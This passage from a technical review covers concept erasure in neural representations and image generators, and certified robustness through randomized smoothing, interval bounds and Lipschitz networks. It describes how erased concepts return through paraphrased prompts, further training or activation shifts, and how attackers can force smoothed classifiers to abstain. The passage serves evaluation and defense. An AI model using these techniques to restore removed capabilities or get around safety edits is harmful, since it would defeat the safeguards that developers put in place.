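Another common check compares an attack's score with the score available from the task label alone. He and colleagues prove that a higher score would reveal conditional leakage, but leakage can also occur when the score is lower. On the X-rays, an attacker who didn't know the diagnosis reached 0.804 after LEACE, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis, yet the representation still added information, as the 0.771 within diagnoses shows. LEACE had disturbed the ranking of patients with different diagnoses, which lowered the overall score, while much of the ranking within each diagnosis survived.

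An informative audit uses separate sets of people to fit the edit, train the attackers and test them. The attackers should include neural networks and should receive the task label even if the release won't contain it. The auditor reports the AUROC within each task class, since an average can hide a class in which the attack works well.

The auditor also needs to know what score an attacker could get by luck. To estimate this, He and colleagues shuffled the attribute labels in the attackers' training data and repeated the attack many times. They treated only scores above 0.578 on the X-rays and 0.523 on CelebA as evidence of leakage. A high score shows a leak, but a low score doesn't rule one out, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

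### Erasing within the task

He and colleagues call their within-class version of LEACE task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It takes the difference between people with and without the attribute separately in each task class, then applies the LEACE formula to both differences at once. The result is a single map that deletes at most two directions and needs no labels once fitted. He and colleagues prove that, on the fitting data, this map achieves linear guardedness within each class with the smallest mean squared change of any affine edit that does so, but it offers no guarantee against nonlinear predictors.

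The AUROCs on the X-rays, using representations from a model trained on chest X-rays, were:

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pneumothorax detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural-network pneumothorax detector | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Attack on tube status, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attack on tube status, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

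TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the damage to the linear detector but protected patients no better than LEACE did. An auditor who looked only at the third row would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more. The extra tube information in that row comes from the diagnosis, which the hospital has agreed to share.

Part of the remaining leak was sampling error, because TC-LEACE had only about 100 images of tubes without pneumothorax to learn from. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE and TC-LEACE on the representations to be released, TC-LEACE reduced the linear attack to about chance and the neural network's AUROC to 0.655, compared with 0.740 after LEACE.

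On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped linear classifiers only where the task and attribute were strongly associated. Across all 85 task-attribute pairs, the improvement wasn't statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Where the association is weak, a developer has little to gain from switching to TC-LEACE.

SPLICE, which Holstege and colleagues renamed SPLINCE in a later version, erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the representations and the task label. Its theorem assumes that the task signal doesn't lie entirely in the direction that the edit deletes. Under that assumption, SPLINCE makes the smallest mean squared change that both guards the attribute and preserves this covariance.

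But SPLINCE removes the attribute's linear signal across the whole population while keeping the task's linear signal, and the impossibility proof covers this combination. Whenever task and attribute are associated, SPLINCE must leave a linear difference within at least one task class. On the X-rays, linear classifiers retrained after SPLINCE scored within 0.01 of those retrained after LEACE.

### Nonlinear erasers

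To stop every predictor from recovering the attribute, an edit must make the representation statistically independent of it, so that the representation's whole distribution is the same in each group. Three recent methods train an edit to approach this independence.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match the groups' distributions directly. Their method, LEOPARD, trains an orthogonal projection to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the groups' averages over infinitely many nonlinear functions of the representation. With the functions they use, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. They don't prove that training reaches zero, or that any useful projection could. Training often left a linear signal behind, so their better version first applies an orthogonal variant of LEACE. The user chooses how many dimensions to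 keep, and a smaller number hides the attribute better but loses more of the other information in the representation.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a related measure. Its method, Obliviator, looks for smooth functions of the representation that vary together with functions of the attribute, and adds up the strength of all such relationships. For a suitable choice of functions, a total of zero implies that the representation and the attribute are independent. Earlier kernel methods instead map the representation to nonlinear features and erase the attribute linearly from them. An attacker can still recover the attribute by applying a nonlinear predictor to those features.

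The stronger target has no closed-form solution. Obliviator approaches it in many small steps. Each step trains a neural network, then rearranges the representation to make the information worth keeping easier to find. Because the training problem isn't convex and the measure is estimated from a sample, the link between a measure of zero and independence doesn't certify any particular trained model. Akbari and colleagues instead try to recover the erased concept with several nonlinear classifiers and report the highest accuracy.

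Simai and colleagues train an encoder to produce the erased representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from it when given the attribute. Their theorem assumes that the erased representation is independent of the attribute, which already means that no predictor can recover the attribute from it. The theorem's conclusion is about the other content. If the decoder can rebuild the original perfectly, no other independent representation keeps more information. A further result bounds how much of the other content is lost when rebuilding is imperfect. Neither result bounds how much of the attribute leaks when independence is only approximate.

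All three methods have been tried on BERT's representations of biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time:

| Eraser | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
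| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The first three rows are from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the others are from Simai and colleagues, who were comparing their own method with a rival. The two papers tested with different classifiers, so small differences between their rows mean little. LEACE lowered profession accuracy by only about two percentage points on similar data, so protecting against nonlinear predictors reduces accuracy considerably more, even with the best of these methods.

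The ranking also depends on how one measures erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with FaRM, an older nonlinear eraser. Gender was easier to predict after FaRM (58.8% accuracy, against 54.1% after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions). But FaRM hid gender better when measured by description length, which reflects how much effort a classifier needs to reach its accuracy.

Akbari and colleagues found that how much accuracy is lost to erasure depends on the model. With representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model and access to profession labels, Obliviator brought accuracy at predicting gender close to chance, with only a mild loss of accuracy at predicting profession. They conclude that much of the loss reflects how a model mixes the two concepts, and not necessarily a link between them in the world. The loss also depends on the sample. When they skewed a set of tweets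 so that one dialect was much more common among the happy ones, erasing the dialect reduced accuracy at recognising sentiment by more.

Some of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable, however good the model. If a representation of the X-rays were fully independent of tube status, any detector using it would report pneumothorax equally often in images with and without a tube. The true rates are 88% with a tube and 11% without. A detector that was right about every image without a tube would therefore report pneumothorax in only 11% of the images with one, and would be wrong about at least 77% of them.

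Even a representation that is fully independent of an attribute can reveal something about it among people with the same task label. He and colleagues show that this must happen if the task and attribute are associated and the representation is still informative about the task. They do so by replacing average scores with probabilities, which extends their impossibility proof to all predictors. A hospital worried about attackers who know the diagnosis would need a nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis. He and colleagues don't provide one and instead suggest access restrictions and data use agreements.

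## Does erasure hold inside a working model?

LEACE's theorem covers a fixed set of vectors and the linear predictors applied to them. In a working model, the edited vectors pass through further nonlinear layers. Many networks, for example, include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the earlier example, an entry is always 0 in one class and equally often −1 and +1 in the other, so its average is 0 in both. This step raises the second class's average to ½, so a linear predictor can pick up the attribute again one layer later.

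The inputs also drift from the sample used to fit the formula, because users can type anything. Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an edit that changes what the model writes also changes the data the edit is applied to.

Erasure can do damage even when no further layers process the result. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) used LEACE to erase the background from fixed representations of bird photographs, in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. They then measured how accurately a classifier recognised the type of bird in the combination of bird and background where it did worst. That accuracy fell from 56.5% to 13.7%. But when they first trained a transformation to disentangle bird from background, accuracy after LEACE was 74.5%. On a set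 of tweets, the same measure rose from 39.2% to 50.5% with LEACE alone.

### Concept scrubbing

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues extend the edit to a whole language model with a procedure called concept scrubbing. It works through the layers in order:

1. Run labelled text into the model and collect the representations that enter the first layer.
2. Compute the LEACE formula from them and apply the edit.
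3. Pass the edited representations through the layer.
4. Compute a new formula from what comes out, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

Fitting every layer's edit at once on the unedited model can fail. Suppose the attribute has two classes, whose average representations at the second layer differ by δ in the unedited model. LEACE produces a map P that deletes exactly that direction, so Pδ = 0. But once the first layer is edited, the second layer receives different inputs, and the averages differ by some other vector, δ′. After P is applied, they still differ by Pδ′, which is zero only if δ′ lies along the same line as δ. Fitting the layers in sequence avoids this because each edit is computed from the representations that the layer will actually receive, at least for text like the sample.

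Scrubbing every layer requires the edit at each layer to be small. INLP deletes so many dimensions that using it at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. Scrubbing with LEACE is practical, although storing the intermediate representations took up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. They used about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the edits and about 4 million more to test them. An automatic tagger labeled the parts of speech. As a control, they deleted as many randomly chosen directions at every layer as the real edit could delete. The table gives the number of bits each model needs to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. The last row is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

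| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

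Random erasure had almost no effect, while LEACE multiplied the number of bits by between 2.5 and 5.6. This is good evidence that the models rely heavily on the directions that encode part of speech, though it's harder to say how heavily. SAL targets the same concept and did far more damage, so some of its effect must come from losing other information, and the same could be true of LEACE to a lesser degree. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models even did worse than the frequency predictor, which ignores context. Missing grammatical information can't explain that by itself, since the frequency predictor doesn't have it either. The edits probably also push later layers into states that didn't occur in training.

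The table is weak evidence about safety. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs that ability to vanish and the rest of the model to keep working. Here the whole model got worse, which is unsurprising because nearly every sentence depends on part of speech. The table also doesn't measure whether a nonlinear predictor could still recover the part of speech. Every layer of the model is nonlinear, so the scrubbed model may still use whatever the linear edit left behind.

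### Steering as a special case

Many developers control models by activation steering, which changes a model's internal representations while it runs. To suppress a concept, they commonly take the difference between the average representations with and without it, scale that difference to length 1, and call it s. They then remove the part of each representation h that points along s:

f(h) = h − ⟨h, s⟩ s

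where ⟨h, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. *MidSteer* proves that this heuristic is exactly LEACE if the representations have a mean of zero and a covariance matrix equal to the identity, meaning that the entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If the covariance matrix Σ is the identity and the mean μ is zero, the two-class LEACE formula shrinks to x − δ(δᵀx)/(δᵀδ), where δ is the difference between the class averages. That is the steering formula with s = δ/‖δ‖.

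Real activations rarely meet either condition. Steering still achieves linear guardedness on the data used to compute s, because it deletes the direction in which the averages differ. What it loses is the smallest possible change. The mean squared changes are

steering: sᵀΣs + ⟨μ, s⟩²  LEACE: 1 / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

For the earlier example with Σ = [2 1; 1 1] and s = (1, 0), steering's figure is 2 and LEACE's is 1. If the first entry had a mean of 3 instead of 0, steering's figure would rise to 11 and LEACE's would still be 1. Most of steering's extra change is a constant shift unrelated to the concept, but the later layers still receive it.

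The experiments in *MidSteer* reveal a larger problem. The researchers tried to erase the concept of horses from several language models, then had another model score their answers from 0 to 10 for how much they concerned horses. They also scored answers about five other subjects, such as cows and legislators. They multiplied the LEACE edit by a strength β, where β = 1 is the strength used in the theorem.

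| Strength β | Llama 2 7B: horses | Llama 2 7B: other subjects | Qwen 2.5 7B: horses | Qwen 2.5 7B: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.6 | 8.4–8.7 | 8.7 | 8.4–8.7 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.3–8.6 | 8.5 | 8.4–8.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.3–8.3 | 6.9 | 8.4–8.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.3–4.6 | 0.6 | 8.3–8.6 |

At strength 1, where the theorem holds, both models wrote about horses almost as before. At strength 3 they hardly wrote about horses, but the theorem no longer applied. An edit of strength β multiplies the covariance between representation and concept by 1 − β, which is zero at β = 1 and −2 at β = 3. At β = 3, the average representations with and without the concept therefore differ by twice as much as in the original, in the opposite direction, and a linear predictor at that layer could easily find the concept. So strength 3 worked on Qwen without a guarantee, and on Llama 2 it also badly damaged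 answers about everything else. Ordinary steering did even worse. At strength 3 on Llama 2, it left the score for horses at 1.5 and reduced the scores for the other subjects to between 1.4 and 3.4.

The edit at strength 1 had more effect on SDXL, an image generator. A score of how well its pictures matched the word "horse" fell from 71.0 to 57.1, while the score for cows barely moved. But the horse score fell further, to about 48, at higher strengths, so strength 1 had not removed horses completely.

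### Closed-form edits of image generators

Because an affine edit can follow a linear layer, a developer can merge the two into a single new weight matrix, and the edited model runs as fast as the old one. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a popular method for text-to-image models, computes new weights directly. Such a model turns each prompt into embeddings, and its cross-attention layers multiply these by matrices to guide the picture. UCE replaces an original matrix W₀ with the matrix W that minimises

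Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

The first sum, over the concepts to erase, is small if the model treats each target cᵢ as it used to treat a harmless substitute cᵢ*. The second, over the concepts to keep, is small if the model treats them as before. The minimum has a closed form, but it is a compromise between the two sums, and neither has to be zero. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares this compromise to a line of best fit, which needn't pass through any of the points.

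With a single target c, the solution is

W − W₀ = W₀(c* − c) · cᵀN⁻¹,  where N = ccᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ

Every embedding x therefore moves by the change intended for the target, multiplied by the number cᵀN⁻¹x. Ideally this number would be 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. But if the target is (1, 0) and the concepts to keep are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the numbers are 0.68, 0.40 and −0.24. The target moves only about two thirds of the way to its substitute, while (0.8, 0.6), which should not move, moves 40% of the distance intended for the target. This conflict arises whenever the target is a weighted sum of the concepts to keep and its substitute would produce a different result.

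Zhang and colleagues remove the compromise with two projections. One chooses as the substitute the mixture of safe concepts closest to the target. The other restricts the change in W to directions that leave every listed concept unchanged. Erasure fails if the target lies within the span of the listed concepts, because any change that preserves them also preserves the target. If the target lies almost within the span, erasing it requires a very large change in W, which could disturb unlisted concepts.

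Both methods were tested on ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, erased one at a time. An image classifier then checked the generated pictures for the objects. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an older image generator and FLUX is a newer one.

| | Erased object still recognised | Loss of accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 85.9% | |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
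| Double projection | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| FLUX, unedited | 90.6% | |
| UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| Double projection | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

Some erasures failed outright, which the averages don't show. After UCE was used to erase golf balls, the classifier still recognised them in 56% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion and 76% of those from FLUX. Erasing cassette players from Stable Diffusion lowered recognition of the other objects by 20.8 points. (UCE's damage to other objects on FLUX was 2.2 points, not the 23.9% given in the paper's discussion.) Artistic styles were harder to remove than objects, even with double projection. After Zhang and colleagues erased Picasso's style, their measure of it fell from 81.5% to 26%.

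Double projection has a proof that the listed concepts stay exactly the same, yet the other objects lost 2.4 points on Stable Diffusion. The proof covers the embeddings of the concepts on their own. In a real prompt, the model adds information about each word's position and its text encoder mixes the words together, so the matrix receives slightly different vectors. In FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoided the position problem by editing an earlier layer, and the loss was smaller.

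### Do erased concepts come back?

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, define the usual goal of these methods as a model that never produces the unwanted image for any prompt on a chosen list. Even if a method achieves this perfectly, the goal doesn't cover other prompts or later changes to the model.

Other prompts often bring erased concepts back. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that tested five erasure methods, found that none could fully eliminate a concept and that erased concepts often reappeared when a prompt described them without naming them. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) attributes incomplete erasure to methods tied to particular wordings. Adding reference pictures can widen coverage, but it may also suppress unrelated things that look similar.

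It isn't always clear how much a developer should erase. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that erasing "vehicle" should also remove "car" and "red car", but testing only the word "vehicle" wouldn't show whether it had. Broader erasure is likely to do more damage to neighbouring concepts, and existing methods already do some. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that these methods fall short in preserving the model's quality, and the tests in *EMMA* showed that they often damage visually related concepts.

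Further training can also undo an erasure. Liu and Zhang tested UCE and Erased Stable Diffusion, which retrains the model to steer away from a concept. After a little more training, the erased concepts often returned in convincing detail. They conclude that the methods suppress a concept without eliminating it. That is plausible, but training on examples of a concept can also teach it afresh. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to test whether the edited model learns the concept faster than a model that had never learned it.

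In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods, including UCE, on 13 concepts. They first confirmed that each edited model had stopped producing the concept. Then, without changing the weights or prompts, they shifted the model's internal activations in a fixed direction derived from the original model. Objects and nudity often returned, while most artistic styles and copyrighted characters did not. Random shifts of the same size rarely had any effect.

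This audit also supplies information from outside the edited model, because the direction comes from a model that still has the concept. A successful recovery shows that the edited model can still respond to that direction, but not that the concept survived intact in its weights. Some recovered pictures contained only a characteristic texture or body part. A failed recovery doesn't prove removal either, because Shi and colleagues tested only certain directions and strengths.

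How much this matters depends on what outsiders can do. If a company offers its image generator only through a website, its main concern is prompts that nobody thought to test. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model or alter its activations, and the company should expect someone to try.

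## What does a robustness certificate prove?

The proof behind randomized smoothing is short enough to give in full.

### The worst-case classifier

Let f be an existing classifier, called the base classifier, and let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Randomized smoothing adds independent noise to each number before the vote, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

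Suppose f labels noisy copies of x as "cat" with probability p > ½. An attacker then adds δ to x, so the noisy copies centre on x + δ. The prediction stays "cat" if f still gives that label with probability above ½. Nobody can analyse a large network well enough to compute this new probability directly, so Cohen and colleagues consider every possible classifier that gives "cat" probability p around x, and find the one that gives it the lowest probability around x + δ. If that lowest probability is above ½, f's probability is too, and the prediction doesn't change.

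To find the worst classifier, compare how likely the noise is to land on a point z in the two cases:

(density around x + δ) / (density around x) = exp( [δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2] / σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier labels points "cat" starting from the lowest ratio, until their total probability around x reaches p. Any other classifier with the same p must swap some of those points for points with a higher ratio, which makes "cat" more likely around x + δ. This argument is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

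The points with the lowest ratio fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In the direction of δ, the noise is a single bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Moving x towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ reduces the probability of "cat" to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

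which is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). That limit is the certified radius. If the leading class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the same argument gives

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

For example, let the noise level be 0.5 and the probability of the leading class 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326, the radius is about 1.16 in the L2 norm.

### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, p is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program guesses the most likely class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then counts how often f returns that class on 100,000 fresh noisy copies. From the count, it computes a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding p, and uses that bound in place of p in the formula. If the bound isn't above ½, the program abstains.

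In the example, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.989 and a radius of about 1.145. With 99 votes out of 100, the bound is only about 0.911 and the radius 0.67. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a bound of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits the radius for any image to 3.8σ, or 1.9 with noise of 0.5, however stable the classifier is.

The 0.1% applies to each certificate separately, so a company that issues a million certificates should expect up to about 1,000 to have a radius that the proof doesn't support.

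Certification is slow. In 2019, certifying a single photograph from ImageNet, a standard dataset with a thousand classes, took 110 seconds. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports 53 seconds for a newer model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the model.

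Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per photograph but abstained on 12% of the photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can often make the program abstain by choosing a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the leading class with barely more than half of the vote. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, as the theorem guarantees, but the vote is too close for the program to identify the leading class.

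### What the optimal radius leaves out

The class probabilities alone can't support a radius larger than R, because for any change longer than R, the classifier with the flat boundary fits those probabilities and gives a different answer. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, R equals the true distance to its boundary.

For other classifiers, R can be much smaller than the true radius. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f returns "cat" everywhere except between −0.66 and 0.66. At x = 0, about 51% of noisy copies fall outside that interval, so the certified radius is 0.025. But moving x in either direction makes noisy copies less likely to fall inside the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns "cat" everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

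A larger certificate therefore requires more information about f, such as the gradient, which measures how quickly p changes as x moves. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found this information relatively weak. Even in the most favourable case, where the gradient is zero, the certificate for p = 0.6 is slightly smaller than the one for p = 0.8 without gradient information.

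Another option is to test f with several kinds of noise while leaving the smoothed classifier unchanged. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that this can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true answer. They also show that when the boundary between classes is sharply curved, the gap between the standard certificate and the best possible one widens as the number of dimensions grows. In tests with noise spread evenly over a ball, they found signs of such a gap for nearly half of the correctly classified images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. But the number of noise distributions in their general proof grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they can reduce it only with prior knowledge of the boundary's shape.

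Using one noise level for every image is another limitation, because low noise can't certify large radii and high noise reduces accuracy at small ones. Choosing a level for each image would avoid this tradeoff, but it breaks a condition of the original theorem, because an attacker's change to the image could also change the noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if the noise level is constant within the certified radius. The method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose the level and certify that the choice is stable. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their error probabilities add up.

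### Why the norm matters

The radius of 1.16 limits the total change to an image. Many researchers instead use the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single entry. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, and changing each of them by a gives an L2 norm of a√d. The certificate therefore covers arbitrary changes to every entry only up to

1.163 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

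Image files commonly store each entry as one of 256 levels, about 0.0039 apart on this scale. The certificate doesn't cover changing every entry by one level, though few people would notice that change. It covers changing a single entry from 0 to 1, but not turning one pixel from black to white, which changes three entries and has an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73.

Cullen and colleagues give the general formula for converting a certificate between norms. A certificate of radius r in the Lp norm covers changes in the Lq norm only up to a radius of min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r. Converting from L2 to L1, the sum of all the absolute changes, leaves the radius unchanged, while converting from L2 to L∞ divides it by √d.

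Cohen and colleagues had suspected that different noise would suit other norms. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed that changing the noise helps little for norms with p above 2. For a wide class of distributions in which the noise in each entry is independent, the largest certifiable radius falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for the L∞ norm. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate.

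For the L2 norm, high resolution is less of a problem. One upper bound on the L2 radius is 5/√d times the typical length of the noise, where d is the input dimension. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, that length is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ at any resolution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this bound and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows, but the bound doesn't imply this for Gaussian noise.

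Classifiers can also tolerate more noise on larger images. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-pixel image into a 56-pixel one and divides the noise's standard deviation by four. A classifier that works with noise σ on the small image could therefore work with 4σ on the large one and certify four times the L2 radius. The bound per pixel would stay the same, because √d is also four times larger.

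### Bounds from the network's weights

Randomized smoothing needs only the base classifier's predictions. Other methods calculate a certificate from the network's weights and usually need a specially trained network.

Interval bound propagation starts with a box that contains every image within ε of the original in the L∞ norm. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, a box with centre c becomes a box with centre Wc. Each new half-width is a sum of the old ones weighted by the absolute values of W's entries, as set out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the method does the same to both ends of each interval. After the last layer, the method certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

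The boxes are usually too large because they ignore how entries depend on each other. Suppose one layer copies a number between −1 and 1 into two entries, and the next layer subtracts one entry from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. These overestimates can build up from layer to layer.

An exact calculation avoids this, but it is NP-hard, and exact verifiers can take exponentially long in the worst case. Developers therefore train networks whose boxes stay small. Training on interval bounds alone lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that the leading methods now combine interval bounds with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples. The combined objective is no longer a valid upper limit on the worst-case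 loss, but this doesn't invalidate the certificate, because a verifier checks the finished network separately. The verifier must be sound, meaning that everything it declares proved is true, even after accounting for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

Lipschitz bounds limit how much a network can amplify a change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its scores never change by more than L times the change in the input. In the L2 norm, the certified radius is

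R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 is there because an attacker can lower one score and raise another at the same time. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is 0.99. The calculation takes one run of the network and has no sampling error.

It is hard to find an L small enough to give a useful radius. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but often one that is too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, which would shrink the radius in the example to less than 0.001. The usual solution, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lipschitz Thinking*, is to build every layer with a constant of 1. Designers often do this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. They must also train the network to keep its highest score well above the others, or the certificates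 will be correct but cover only a tiny radius.

Most language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention layers. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Designers can replace them with modified versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz bound. When the input changes by δ, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ, however erratic the base classifier is. The noise provides this stability, so the designer doesn't have to build it into each layer, as other designers do.

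### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) achieved some of the best results for methods without sampling error, using Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. The table shows their largest models, with radii in the L2 norm. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are datasets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes.

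| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.42 | 45.5% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet rows come from two models, one trained for radius 0.14 and the other for radius 1. At radius 1, more than three quarters of the photographs were either misclassified or lacked a large enough certificate. Training for the larger radius also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs, leaving that model 16 points less accurate than the other.

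Randomized smoothing does better at large radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs at radius 1, although each certificate has a small chance of error. Their classifier was 57% accurate without an attack. Sun and colleagues have since improved on earlier smoothing methods, with relative gains of 17.1% on ImageNet at radius 1 and 20.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75. Their method uses about 60% more computation per prediction.

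The smoothing theorem holds whether or not the base classifier was trained on noisy images, but these results depend on that training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists results for an older method on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. Certified accuracy was 69.8% with training on noisy images and 10.2% without it, which is about what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

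### Correct, untouched, or merely stable

If a model confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate guarantees only that the model will make the same mistake for every similar picture. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but researchers can calculate it only because they know the right answers for their test images, and a deployed system doesn't have the right answers for the images it receives.

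Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always returns the same class, to which they give a probability of 0.75. With noise of 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a radius of about 0.34. On ImageNet, the classifier would classify only 0.1% of the photographs correctly.

Cullen and colleagues also prove that you can't tell from the existence of a certificate whether someone has already altered the input. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat by more than its certified radius, until the model confidently classifies it as a dog. The altered picture can get its own certificate for "dog". Altered pictures may tend to have smaller certified radii because they lie near a decision boundary, but no theorem guarantees this.

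If the received picture has a certified radius of 1.16, every picture within that distance gets the same label. An attacker who could only make changes smaller than that can't have changed the label, because the original picture is also within that distance. To use this argument, a company needs a reason other than the certificate to believe that the attacker was limited to such changes.

Certificates can help an attacker, because they reveal where searching for adversarial examples would be futile. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

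Many realistic changes are far larger than the radii in the table, even when they look minor. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel changes 224 pixels completely, a change with an L2 norm of √672, or about 26. Small rotations can have similar effects. Adding a white sticker of 20 by 20 pixels to a black surface is a change with a norm of about 35. Rewording a sentence needs a different measure, such as the number of words or characters edited, because text has no pixel values.

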